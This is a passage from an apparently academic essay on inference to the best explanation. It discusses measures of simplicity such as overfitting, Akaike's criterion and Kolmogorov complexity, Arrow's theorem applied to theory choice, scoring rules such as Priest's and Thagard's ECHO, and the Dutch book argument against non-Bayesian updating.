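The number of things in a theory can also be a poor guide to its flexibility. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, point out that quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and charged particles, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions. By contrast, an equation they mention has only one parameter but can trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant.

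### Grue

Measuring the length of a theory doesn't avoid these problems, because length depends on the language we use. This is why Sider brought up "grue" (green if examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue). Every emerald examined before the date fits "All emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "All emeralds are green".

We can't tell from the form of definitions which language to use, because each language makes its own predicates look simple. "Grue" looks complicated to us because we have to mention a date to define it. Goodman, who invented the word, answered that someone who grew up speaking of grue and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green". A thing is bleen if someone examined it before the date and it was blue, or if nobody did and it is green. A speaker of that language would define "green" as "examined before the date and grue, or not examined before it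 and bleen".

Goodman proposed favouring words that people have often used in past generalisations. This favours "green", but it makes the choice depend on the history of a language. It also gives little help with new theoretical words such as "electron", which had no history of successful use when physicists introduced it.

### Curves that fit too well

Scientists have a practical reason to care about the number of adjustable parameters. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), explains it with curve-fitting. Suppose we have measured y at n different values of x. There is always a polynomial with n coefficients that passes exactly through all n points:

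$$y = a_1x^{n-1} + a_2x^{n-2} + \dots + a_{n-1}x + a_n.$$

Some of the measurements are probably wrong, and the curve passes through those too.

To see how this affects predictions, suppose the truth is y = x, and we measure y as 1, 2, 4 and 4 when x is 1, 2, 3 and 4. The third measurement is too high by 1. A cubic, which has four coefficients, fits all four points exactly. The best straight line is y = 1.1x, which misses them all slightly. Now suppose we measure y correctly as 5 when x is 5. The cubic had predicted −1, so we replace it with a polynomial that has five coefficients and fits all five points.

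| | At x = 5 | At x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5 | 6 |
| Straight line fitted to four points | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Cubic fitted to four points | −1 | −14 |
| Five-coefficient polynomial fitted to five points | 5 (fitted) | 16 |

Both polynomials overfit the data. One bad measurement has ruined them, and adding a good one has moved the prediction for x = 6 from −14 to 16. The straight line also has the advantage, which Williamson stresses, that it can help us spot a bad measurement. It misses the third point by 0.7 and the others by 0.4 or less, which gives us a reason to check the third measurement. A curve that passes through every point gives us no reason to suspect any of them.

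Williamson gives the search for a definition of knowledge as an example of overfitting in philosophy. For decades philosophers proposed definitions, met counterexamples, and added clauses, much as ancient astronomers added epicycles to save their model of the planets. He grants that we usually can't count the parameters of a philosophical theory, because there are too many arbitrary ways to do it.

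### Akaike's criterion

How much worse may a simpler curve fit before we should prefer a more complicated one? Norton's chapter *Simplicity in Model Selection* recalls that weighing simplicity had seemed to philosophers to require "the highest level of human insight" rather than a mechanical rule. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober pointed out to them that statisticians already had such a rule. The best known comes from the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who published it in 1973. His criterion gives a score to a whole family of curves, such as all straight lines or all cubics:

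$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L.$$

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the likelihood of the best-fitting curve in the family. A lower score is better.

The term 2k corrects for fitting the curve to noise. Suppose that the true curve is a polynomial in our family, and that we measure each miss in units of the typical error. When we fit the family to n points, the squared misses add up to n − k on average, because each of the k parameters lets the curve follow some of the noise. If we repeat all n measurements, the squared misses of the same curve add up to n + k on average. The total for the old data is therefore lower than the total for new data by 2k on average.

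We can now compare the line and the cubic. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then −2 ln L is the sum of the squared misses divided by σ², plus a constant that is the same for both families. The line misses the four points by 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, and the squares add up to 0.70. Suppose σ is 0.5. Leaving out the constant, the scores are

$$\text{line: } \frac{0.70}{0.25} + 2\times 2 = 6.8, \qquad \text{cubic: } 0 + 2\times 4 = 8.$$

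The line wins. If the instrument were twice as precise, with σ = 0.25, the line would score 11.2 + 4 = 15.2 and the cubic would still score 8, so the cubic would win. This makes sense, because a more precise instrument is less likely to be off by 0.7. But to choose between the line and the cubic, we have to know or estimate how precise the instrument is.

Akaike's criterion improves on "prefer simpler theories, within reason" because it is exact and has a proof behind it. As Sober says, Akaike proved that the formula gives unbiased estimates of predictive accuracy, meaning estimates that are right on average. He did not prove that the family with the best score contains the true curve. If the true curve is slightly bent and we have only a few noisy measurements, a straight line may well predict better than a more flexible curve, although every straight line is false. Statisticians with other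 aims use other rules, such as the Bayesian information criterion, which replaces 2k with k ln n. With 100 measurements, each extra parameter then adds about 4.6 to the score instead of 2, so the two rules can disagree about the same data.

The criterion also gives no reason to prefer green to grue. Let y* equal y for measurements made before 2030, and y + 100 for later ones. The family of straight lines in y* has two parameters, like the family of straight lines in y, and fits everything measured so far equally well. The two families therefore get the same score, but they make very different predictions for 2030.

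### Why counting parameters is not a definition

Williamson doesn't think the number of parameters defines simplicity. A sine wave has three parameters (height, frequency and starting point), while a cubic has four. Yet a sine wave with a high enough frequency goes up and down so often that it can fit all sorts of data, including data that a cubic fits perfectly and that show no sign of a wave. Scientists would think it bizarre to prefer the sine wave in that case, even though it has fewer parameters, unless they had a theoretical reason to expect a wave.

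His other example comes from Georg Cantor's work on infinity. We can code several real numbers as one. For instance, taking digits in turn from 0.123… and 0.789… gives 0.172839…, and anyone who knows the method can recover the originals. A theory with a hundred parameters therefore has an equivalent with only one. Williamson concludes that counting parameters is a useful but imperfect guide to "something subtler", namely how easily a theory could have fitted the data, whatever they were.

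Statisticians also have an exact measure of flexibility, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. For a family of curves, it is the size of the largest set of points that the family can separate in every possible way, with some curve passing above whichever points we pick and below the rest. It is four for cubics and infinite for sine waves, so sine waves count as far more flexible, as Williamson thinks they should. Coding several parameters as one doesn't change the dimension, because the family still contains the same curves. So his examples count against measuring flexibility by the number of parameters, but not against measures in general.

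Still, a flexible family of curves doesn't always predict badly. Dubova and colleagues describe polynomials fitted to noisy data from a cubic. Straight lines predicted poorly, cubics predicted well, and polynomials of degree 20 overfitted the data, but polynomials of degree 1,000 predicted well again. With so many coefficients, many curves fit the data closely, and the usual fitting methods seem to produce smooth ones. To know how flexible a theory is in practice, we may have to know how scientists fit it as well as which curves it allows.

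Williamson suggests that scientists may learn to recognise when a theory has too much freedom by training and gaining experience in a particular sub-discipline. The standard is whatever it takes to predict reasonably well in that area. This is his clearest statement in favour of judgement, but on this account scientists can find out that they have judged badly, because their predictions will fail.

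### Kolmogorov complexity

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and others developed the most general measure of simplicity in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is precisely defined as the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a million digits produced by tossing a coin almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Since we can write theories and data as strings, we could look for the theory that gives the shortest total description of itself and the data.

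However, the length of a program depends on the programming language. If U and V are two general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

$$|K_U(s) - K_V(s)| \le c.$$

We can write a translator from language U to language V, or the reverse, and put it in front of any program. The translator's length is fixed, so the choice of language hardly matters for very long strings. But a translator may take up thousands of symbols, while the statements of two rival laws may differ in length by only ten. In that case one law can be simpler in U and the other simpler in V. We could even design a language in which our favourite theory has a name one symbol long, and someone who grew up with "grue" could do the same for theirs.

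Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable: no program can work it out for every string. If there were such a program, we could use it to write another that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than some number N. Writing N takes far fewer than N symbols when N is large, so for a large enough N the whole program would be shorter than N. It would then print a string that, by definition, no program that short can print. We can often find a short description of some data, but there is no general method for showing that it is the shortest.

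If simplicity were Kolmogorov complexity, IBE would be non-algorithmic in the strongest sense, since no algorithm could always rank theories correctly. But this does little to support those who defend judgement, because there is no reason to think that scientists could do it either. In practice, statisticians who look for short descriptions restrict themselves to a coding scheme in which they can calculate the shortest one, and they have to choose the scheme.

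The philosopher Ronald Giere claimed that the theoretical virtues have no real content and are only rhetoric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on abduction replies that formal work on simplicity has made it hard to maintain that they have no content. The reply is right about curves and strings, for which we now have several exact measures of simplicity and proofs about what those measures achieve. It is less clear that the measures help with Darwin's theory or with Tim and Harry, where nobody has written down a family of curves and there is no obvious language in which to count symbols.

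### Roche: simplicity and probability

Even an agreed measure wouldn't show that simpler theories are more probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* does, however, note that a theory on which *a* exists can't be less probable than a theory on which *a* and *b* both exist. This holds only if the simpler theory leaves open whether *b* exists. Sober calls the principle that favours such a theory a "razor of silence". A "razor of denial" would favour "*a* exists and *b* doesn't" over "*a* and *b* exist", which the laws of probability don't support. But scientists who appeal to simplicity usually want to deny that the extra thing exists.

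Roche argues against the general claim that, other things being equal, the simpler of two theories is more probable given the evidence. For theories T₁ and T₂ and evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(T_1\mid E)}{P(T_2\mid E)} = \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)} \times \frac{P(E\mid T_1)}{P(E\mid T_2)}.$$

If the "other things" include the priors and the likelihoods, both ratios on the right are 1. The theories then have the same posterior, so simplicity makes no difference. If the other things don't include them, the priors and likelihoods can still happen to be equal, and in those cases the simpler theory again has no advantage.

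Roche adapts an example of such a case from Sober. Species D was the ancestor of C, and C was the ancestor of both A and B. D had no wings, but A and B have them. On one theory, there was a change, from wingless to winged or back, on exactly one of the three branches of this family tree. On a rival theory, which is less simple, there were changes on exactly two. If the chance of a change on each branch is 0.5, both theories have a prior of 3 × 0.5³ = 0.375. With one change, A and B both have wings only if it happened between D and C. With two, they both have wings only if each gained them separately from a wingless C. The evidence therefore has a probability of one third on each theory, and the two theories remain equally probable.

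Now suppose that change is rare, with a chance of 0.1 on each branch. The priors become

$$3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.243 \quad\text{and}\quad 3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 = 0.027,$$

and the simpler theory is nine times as probable as its rival. Roche says that its likelihood is higher too, but his figures, 0.081 and 0.009, are the probabilities of each theory and the evidence together. The likelihoods are still one third each, so the whole advantage comes from the priors. This only strengthens his conclusion that simpler theories are often more probable because of what we already know about the subject, such as how rarely wings evolve, and not because they are simple. Jansson and Tallant (2016), in *Quantitative parsimony*, can accept this, since they defend a preference for fewer individual things on grounds of probability only in particular episodes.

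A defender of simplicity could still claim that simpler theories deserve higher priors when we have no relevant background knowledge. Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed something like this for equations in 1921, and Roche's example doesn't refute it, because in that example we know how often wings change. But Karl Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. Every straight line is also a quadratic curve whose first coefficient is zero, so "the truth is a straight line" can't be more probable than "the truth is a line or a quadratic". To follow Wrinch and Jeffreys, we would have to compare straight lines with quadratics that aren't straight, and probability theory gives us no reason to favour the lines.

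The argument from overfitting avoids this problem, since it concerns prediction, but it may not extend to philosophy as Williamson hopes. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, argues that simplicity protects scientists against random noise, whereas errors in philosophers' intuitions usually come from systematic bias. If a bias added 1 to all four measurements in the example above, the best line would move up by 1, its misses would stay the same, and nothing would look wrong. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, examined four accounts of why simplicity matters in science and found that none extends naturally to the philosophical arguments he considered. Brenner replies that anyone who trusts simplicity in science but not in metaphysics needs to identify a relevant difference between them. McIntyre's distinction between noise and bias looks like one, at least for the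 argument from overfitting. Williamson does say that the errors he worries about are systematic, since they come from mental shortcuts that all humans share. His argument may still work if a shortcut misleads us about only a few cases, because a simple theory could then make those cases stand out.

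## Attempts to combine the virtues into one ranking

Even if everyone agreed how simple, strong and accurate each theory was, one theory might be simpler and its rival stronger. To say which was better overall, a scientist would need a way to combine the virtues, and Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists don't share one.

### Kuhn's values

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn lists five features of a good theory: accuracy, consistency (with itself and with accepted theories in related fields), broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness, meaning that it leads to new findings. Kuhn thinks that scientists share these criteria and rely on them. But scientists who share them can still disagree, because each criterion is imprecise and the criteria often conflict.

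He illustrates this with the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, which put the Sun there. Copernicus's theory was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Ptolemy's theory was more consistent with the physics of the time, which explained falling stones and water pumps by assuming a stationary Earth at the centre. Copernicus's theory was simpler in only one sense. To explain the general features of planetary motion, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Calculating where Mars would be next month took about as much work with either theory.

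Even when theories are judged only on accuracy, one can do better on some facts and its rival on others. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, which phlogiston theorists had hardly tried to do. But the phlogiston theory could explain why metals resemble each other much more than the ores they come from. Chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more, and Kuhn thinks they could reasonably disagree.

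Kuhn concludes that the criteria work as values, not rules. They influence a scientist's choice without dictating it, so two reasonable people can weigh them differently and choose different theories. He thinks science benefits from these differences. If Kepler and everyone else had insisted on greater accuracy before adopting Copernicus's theory, nobody would have made the improvements that eventually made it more accurate.

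Kuhn sometimes said that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing theories. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that this could mean two very different things. Kuhn meant that there are many acceptable algorithms, each with its own weights, and no way to single out the right one. It could also mean that there is no acceptable algorithm at all. Okasha also thinks that the conflict between criteria is a deeper problem than their imprecision. We can always split an imprecise criterion into precise ones, such as "needs few circles" and "is easy to calculate with", but then we have to weigh those against each other.

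### Arrow's theorem

To explore the bleaker possibility, Okasha borrows a theorem about voting. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could turn its members' rankings of some alternatives into one ranking for everybody. Okasha puts theories in place of the alternatives and criteria in place of the members. Each criterion yields a ranking, for instance from the simplest theory to the most complicated, and we want a rule that turns these into an overall ranking. Arrow proposed four conditions:

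- Unrestricted domain: the rule must produce an overall ranking however the theories rank on each criterion. This excludes rules that work only in convenient cases.
- Weak Pareto: if A is better than B on every criterion, A must come above B overall. This excludes rules that ignore the criteria, such as putting older theories first.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of A and B must depend only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on where a third theory comes.
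- Non-dictatorship: there must be no criterion such that the theory that does better on it always comes higher overall. This excludes ranking theories by their fit with the evidence and using simplicity only to break ties.

Each condition looks harmless, but Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four if there are at least three alternatives.

Majority rule is a natural candidate, and it fails in an instructive way. Suppose that three theories rank as follows.

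| | Simplicity | Strength | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Theory A beats theory B on simplicity and fit, B beats C on simplicity and strength, and C beats A on strength and fit. Majority rule therefore ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, so whichever theory we choose, another beats it on most of the criteria.

We could avoid such cycles by giving points for places, but then we would violate independence. Suppose that A, B and C come in that order on three of Kuhn's five criteria, and in the order B, A, C on the other two. With two points for a first place and one for a second, A beats B by 8 points to 7. Now suppose we discover that we had underrated C on those last two criteria, and the order there is really B, C, A. B then beats A by 7 points to 6, although A and B compare on each criterion exactly as they did before.

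Okasha thinks that Arrow's conditions are as reasonable for theories as for votes. If he is right, and if all we have is a ranking of theories by each virtue, then there is no defensible rule for combining the virtues. This is worse than the situation Kuhn described, in which scientists disagree but each can use a defensible rule.

Another response is to accept the cycles. Baumann (2005), in *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'*, argues that a rational scientist may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that there is then no best theory. He thinks this can happen even when we can measure the virtues. Suppose D explains more than E, and E more than F, but each is also slightly more complicated than the next. If each small difference is negligible, D is better than E and E is better than F. But the two differences together may be large enough to matter, so that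 F is better than D. Baumann admits that it is hard to think of a historical case in which such a cycle lasted long.

Giving each theory a total score instead of comparing theories in pairs avoids Baumann's cycle, since numbers can't form a cycle. Baumann objects that this assumes a single quality of "goodness" behind all the criteria, but that assumption seems unnecessary. A university can add up an applicant's marks in history and chemistry without believing they measure the same thing. It only has to decide how much each subject should count, although the equivalent decision is the hard part of scoring theories.

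### Ways around the theorem

If there are only two theories, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, and majority rule meets all four conditions. Most of Kuhn's examples involve two theories, but scientists often have more to choose from, as climate scientists do when they compare models. A strict empiricist might instead let fit with the evidence override the other virtues, which would make it a dictator in Arrow's sense. But this risks overfitting. With the four measurements, a scientist who put fit first would have chosen the cubic.

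Okasha prefers a solution from the economist Amartya Sen. Rankings contain very little information. A ranking shows that A is simpler than B, but not by how much. Sen therefore replaced rankings with scores. Scores alone don't solve the problem, because we also need to compare the criteria with each other, for instance by asking whether a gain in simplicity makes up for a loss of strength. If we allow enough of these comparisons, some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions.

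Akaike's criterion is close to being such a rule, since it trades fit against the number of parameters at a fixed rate. Bayes' theorem similarly ranks theories by multiplying the prior by the likelihood. If T₁ has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.2, and T₂ has 0.3 and 0.5, then T₂ ranks higher, by 0.15 to 0.12. If the priors had been 0.8 and 0.1, T₁ would have ranked higher, by 0.16 to 0.05, although T₁ would still have had the higher prior and T₂ the higher likelihood. Both rules accept only certain numbers as inputs (a probability can't be more than 1, for example), so they don't strictly have an unrestricted domain. But Bayes' theorem escapes the impossibility because it uses the sizes of the numbers and not just their order, and Okasha proves that the restriction on its domain isn't how it escapes.

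In his reply to Okasha, *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2015), Stegenga doubts that this helps much, because he thinks we can rarely compare the virtues in the way Sen's solution requires. Okasha answers in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015) that he never claimed we always could. Scoring fruitfulness, for example, does seem hopeless. And where we have scores, we face Kuhn's problem again, because many rules meet Arrow's conditions and scientists have to choose one. Statisticians and Bayesians have arguments for their rules, which might narrow the choice.

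The philosopher Michael Morreau objects to unrestricted domain instead. He argues that some criteria are rigid, meaning that they could not have ranked the same theories differently. If Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's, it would have been simpler whatever astronomers had observed. A rule therefore doesn't need to cover a case in which Ptolemy's theory is simpler. Fit isn't rigid, because the observations could have been different.

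Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, uses a toy model to show how much difference this can make. There are 47,293 ways to rank seven theories if we allow ties, so two criteria could in principle give more than 2.2 billion combinations of rankings. In one of Morreau's examples, seven theories have only one possible ranking by simplicity and there are only 511 possible sets of data, so at most 511 combinations can occur.

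Okasha accepts most of this, but replies that Arrow's other conditions can still conflict when far fewer combinations are possible. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark, for the case of one rigid criterion, one flexible criterion and no ties. Some rules meet the other conditions in that case, but any three theories include at least one pair that a single criterion settles by itself. Morreau also proves a variant of the theorem that limits the available rules in parts of his own model.

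The cycle in the table can arise even if Morreau's objection is right. Suppose that simplicity and strength are both rigid, so that A, B and C could not have ranked differently on either. Scientists will still get a cycle if their data happen to favour C over A and A over B. So restricting the possible rankings in this way may allow some acceptable rule, but majority rule can still produce cycles.

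### Priest's weighted sum

Priest's proposal for choosing a logic is an explicit scoring rule. Priest (2016), in *Logical Disputes and the a Priori*, gives each theory T a score μ on each criterion, from −10 to 10, and each criterion a weight w. The "rationality index" of the theory is

$$\rho(T) = w_1\mu_1(T) + w_2\mu_2(T) + \dots + w_n\mu_n(T),$$

and we should prefer the theory with the highest index. Priest's criteria include fit with the data, simplicity, consistency, power, and not being ad hoc. He considers only theories that already do a reasonable job of accounting for the data. He doesn't think that logicians actually make this calculation, but he thinks we can understand their arguments as disputes about the numbers in it.

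The result can depend entirely on the weights. Suppose that logic A scores 9 for simplicity and 4 for strength, and logic B scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, A wins by 13 to 12. If strength counts double, the totals are

$$A: 9 + 2\times 4 = 17, \qquad B: 5 + 2\times 7 = 19,$$

and B wins. The switch comes when strength counts for one and a third times as much as simplicity. Two logicians could agree on all four scores and still choose different logics, which is just what Kuhn described. Priest has no method for setting the weights, and he expects people to disagree about how much consistency should count.

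Multiplying the scores doesn't avoid weights, because we still have to choose what power to raise each virtue's scores to, and the powers act as weights. If we multiply the plain scores, A wins by 36 to 35, and if we doubled all the scores for strength, A would still win, by 72 to 70. Multiplication is one of the rules that get around Arrow's theorem, provided that each scale has a true zero and no negative scores. But someone who cares more about strength could square the scores for strength before multiplying, and B would then win by 245 to 144.

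A weighted sum can also count the same fault twice. Priest notes that his criteria overlap. In classical logic, an inconsistent theory implies every claim, including that we saw the Sun turn green yesterday, so it does badly on both consistency and fit with the data. We have to decide whether to penalise the theory once or twice before we add up its scores.

Priest and Williamson would probably disagree about the scores as well. *Logical Abductivism* traces their dispute mainly to what they count as data. Priest wants a logic to account for our considered judgements about everyday arguments, including arguments about sentences like "This sentence is not true". Williamson points out that in most sciences no one needs to talk about whether sentences are true. The two could therefore give classical logic very different scores for fit with the data, whatever weight they gave it.

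Priest admits it is unrealistic to expect exact scores, but hopes people will agree closely enough on rough ones. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes using grades such as "very good" and "fair" instead of numbers. He adapts a result about elections to show that infinitely many rules for combining grades meet conditions much like Arrow's. He recommends one that compares the theories' median grades.

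He tries it on Kuhn's example. An astronomer around 1600 might have graded Ptolemy's theory good for accuracy, good for consistency and fair for simplicity, and Copernicus's theory good, bad and very good on the same criteria. Both have a median of "good". The tie-break favours the theory whose other grades are closer together, so Ptolemy's wins. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's wins. Grades are easier to assign than numbers, but the astronomer still needs weights. He also has to use one scale for every criterion, so he is already comparing accuracy with simplicity when he grades one theory "good" for accuracy and another "good" for simplicity.

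### Thagard and ECHO

In his 1978 paper "The Best Explanation", the Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard proposed comparing theories on three criteria, so that nobody has to grade a theory as a whole. He drew the criteria from the arguments of Lavoisier, Darwin and the physicists who defended the wave theory of light. A theory is better if it explains more kinds of facts, if it needs fewer special assumptions to explain them, and if its explanations resemble others that already work. Darwin, for instance, compared natural selection to the breeding of pigeons. The paper gave no formula for combining the criteria, but in 1989 Thagard published a computer program, ECHO, that combines them.

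A user of ECHO enters a list of propositions and states which of them report evidence, which hypotheses explain which propositions, which explanations are analogous, and which propositions contradict each other. The program builds a network with one unit for each proposition. Links with positive weights join each hypothesis to the propositions it helps explain, and links with negative weights join propositions that contradict each other. Positive links also join the evidence to a special unit whose activation is always 1, so evidence has some support of its own. ECHO accounts for simplicity by lowering the weights of a explanation's links in proportion when it needs several hypotheses together (Mills and Gutierrez 2016, *Paul Thagard Explanatory Coherence*).

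Each unit has an activation between −1 and 1, which starts near 0. At every step, the program works out the input to each unit j by multiplying the activation of every linked unit by the weight of the link and adding up the results:

$$n_j = \sum_i w_{ij}a_i.$$

It then replaces the unit's activation aⱼ with

$$a_j(1-d) + n_j(1-a_j) \ \text{ if } n_j > 0, \qquad a_j(1-d) + n_j(a_j+1) \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

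The number d, often 0.05, makes activation fade unless the unit keeps getting support. The program repeats the calculation until the activations stop changing. It accepts the propositions that end up with positive activation and rejects those with negative activation.

In the example of Tim and Harry, suppose we learn that Harry not only jogged with Tim but also went to his birthday party. The hypothesis that they have made up explains both facts. The hypothesis that they are still enemies, and met only to settle a debt, explains the jogging but not the party. If the explanatory links have a weight of 0.04, the links from the special unit to the evidence 0.05, and the link between the two contradictory hypotheses −0.06, the network settles with an activation of about 0.52 for reconciliation and −0.15 for the debt. It therefore accepts the first hypothesis and rejects the second. If we weaken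 the negative link to −0.02, the activations are about 0.46 and 0.23, so the network accepts both hypotheses even though they contradict each other.

The programmer has to choose these settings beforehand. Mills and Gutierrez list five: how much the program tolerates rival hypotheses, how much simplicity matters, how much analogy matters, how quickly activation fades, and how much independent support the evidence gets. The settings seem arbitrary to them. Thagard replies that they are less arbitrary if the same settings work in many different cases.

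There is some evidence that it does. ECHO ranked oxygen above phlogiston, evolution above creationism, and the wave theory of light above the particle theory, as scientists eventually did. Thagard also applied it to the arguments in murder trials. But he took the inputs for the oxygen case from Lavoisier's own argument against phlogiston, and those for evolution from Darwin's argument against creationism. Lavoisier had no reason to dwell on how well phlogiston explained the similarity of metals. A defender of phlogiston could have added that similarity to the evidence, which would have increased the support for phlogiston. The user also decides how to divide up the evidence. If the user enters one fact as two propositions, any hypothesis that explains it gets two links instead of one, so ECHO still faces the earlier difficulty of counting phenomena.

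The program still has uses despite these choices. Thagard says in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* that computer models let us compare explanatory and probabilistic accounts of inference in much finer detail than before. ECHO also makes it easier to locate a disagreement, because two people who get different results from it must have entered different propositions, links or settings.

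### Rules that take too long

Even when we have all the inputs a rule needs, following it may take too long. In 1991 the computer scientist Tom Bylander and three colleagues studied the task of finding the most plausible combination of hypotheses that explains all the data. They assumed that we already know what each combination would explain and how plausible it is. A doctor who considers 60 possible diseases, any number of which the patient might have, faces 2⁶⁰ combinations. A computer that checked a billion combinations a second would need about 37 years to check them all.

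There are often shortcuts, but Bylander and his colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method, such as planning the shortest route through many cities. The difficulty comes partly from hypotheses that rule each other out, partly from hypotheses that cancel each other's effects, and partly from requiring the most plausible combination instead of an adequate one. They also identified a restricted class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt later proved that finding the most coherent set of propositions is also NP-hard. ECHO usually settles quickly, but it is not guaranteed to find the best set.

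Checking every combination is a rule that always gives the right answer in the end, so none of this shows that there is no rule. A doctor can't consider 2⁶⁰ combinations either, so it doesn't favour human judgement. She works from a short list, as Lipton said, and may leave out the right answer.

The Greek philosopher Stathis Psillos drew a different lesson from the attempts to program abduction, arguing in "Abduction: Between Conceptual Richness and Computational Complexity" (2000) that the more adequately a model represents explanation, the harder it is to compute. Many programs stay manageable by treating explanation as little more than deduction. They count a hypothesis as explaining an observation if the hypothesis and some background knowledge together entail it. But the length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the Sun entail the pole's height, and the shadow doesn't explain why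 the pole is that high. A program that looks only for entailments also ignores mechanism and unification, which for Lipton are a large part of what makes an explanation lovely. Psillos's criticism applies to the programs people had written, and a better one might include more of what they left out. Still, a fast program for "abduction" may not be carrying out inference to the best explanation.

### Is there a rule?

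Of these arguments, only Arrow's theorem and its variants could show that no acceptable rule exists. They show it for a special case, where we have at least three theories, know only how they rank on each criterion, and must allow for a wide enough variety of rankings. Even in that case, someone can avoid the conclusion by rejecting one of Arrow's conditions. Kuhn's examples show that scientists have not agreed on a rule, and he never denied that individual scientists might each have one.

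Priest, Boyer-Kassem and Thagard all provide algorithms in the ordinary sense. Once someone has entered the scores, grades or links and chosen the weights, a clerk who knew nothing about the subject could work out the answer. The astronomers who argued about Copernicus could all have done that arithmetic, but they disagreed about the inputs, such as which kind of simplicity to count and how much it mattered. Judgement may have supplied these inputs, as with the probabilities for Tim and Harry, but neither Kuhn's examples nor Arrow's theorem shows that no rule could supply them.

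## Explanatory judgement and probability

Bayes' theorem combines priors with likelihoods in a fixed way, so unlike Priest's sum, it leaves no weights to choose. It also contains no term for explanation. Bas van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), used this to pose a dilemma for anyone who gives extra weight to hypotheses that explain the evidence well. If her rule always agrees with Bayes' theorem, appealing to explanation makes no difference. If it sometimes disagrees, a bookmaker who knows her rule can offer her bets that she will consider fair but that together guarantee she loses money.

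### The betting argument

Van Fraassen learned the argument from David Lewis, who presented it at Princeton in the 1970s but didn't publish it until 1999. An example from Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, makes it easier to follow. An urn contains three balls. Either two are violet and one is green, or two are green and one is violet, and you think these equally likely. You draw a ball and it is violet. The hypothesis that most of the balls are violet explains this better than its rival does, and by Bayes' theorem its probability rises to

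$$\frac{\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}}{\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

Suppose you think a good explanation deserves more credit than this, so your rule raises its probability to 3/4. If you draw a green ball, you also raise the probability that most of the balls are green to 3/4.

Suppose a ticket pays £120 if the ball you draw has the majority colour. Before the draw, you think the chance of this is 2/3, so you sell the ticket to a bookmaker for £80, which you consider a fair price. Once you have seen the ball, your rule raises the probability to 3/4, so you buy the ticket back for £90, which you now consider fair. You have lost £10, whichever colour you drew and whatever was in the urn. To arrange this, the bookmaker had to know your rule, but no more about the urn than you did.

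Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Lewis proved that anyone whose plan for revising her probabilities departs from Bayes' theorem is open to one.

One reply is that few people ever meet such a bookmaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms pointed out that other benefits might outweigh this kind of loss. For example, a rule that loses bets might lead us to the truth faster.

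Igor Douven, a leading defender of rules of this kind, also suggested that you could avoid the loss by changing your priors so that Bayes' theorem alone would take you to 3/4. Pettigrew shows that if you treat the two colours alike, those priors require you to believe that an urn in which two out of three balls are violet yields a violet ball three times out of four, which nobody who knows the urn's contents should believe.

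### Can you escape by having no rule?

People who think of IBE as judgement may think the argument doesn't apply to them. Gijsbers's *Explanation and determination* (2011) says that recent defenders of IBE claim only that explanatory considerations inform our judgements of how probable a hypothesis is. The bookmaker made his £10 because he knew beforehand that you would go up to 3/4. If you had no settled way of responding to evidence, he wouldn't know whether to buy the ticket first or sell it. Van Fraassen himself thinks people can change their minds reasonably without following a rule, and the part of his book that contains the dilemma is called "Belief as Rational but Lawless".

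But the bookmaker only needs to be able to predict you, even if you can't state your rule. If you reliably become more confident in good explanations than Bayes' theorem allows, someone who has watched you for long enough can profit from it, just as a poker player can profit from an opponent's habits. Lipton's comparison with grammar strengthens this objection, because someone with an internalised grammar is very predictable. You could reply that your judgement departs from Bayes' theorem in both directions, depending on the case. Then the bookmaker can't exploit you so easily, but you can no longer say that better explanations generally deserve extra confidence.

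A role for judgement is easier to defend where Bayes' theorem gives no answer. When Einstein proposed general relativity, for example, astronomers had to decide how seriously to take it without an earlier probability to revise.

### Lipton: where the probabilities come from

Lipton accepted Bayes' theorem but denied that it made explanation redundant. He proposed that people arrive at their priors and likelihoods partly by thinking about explanation.

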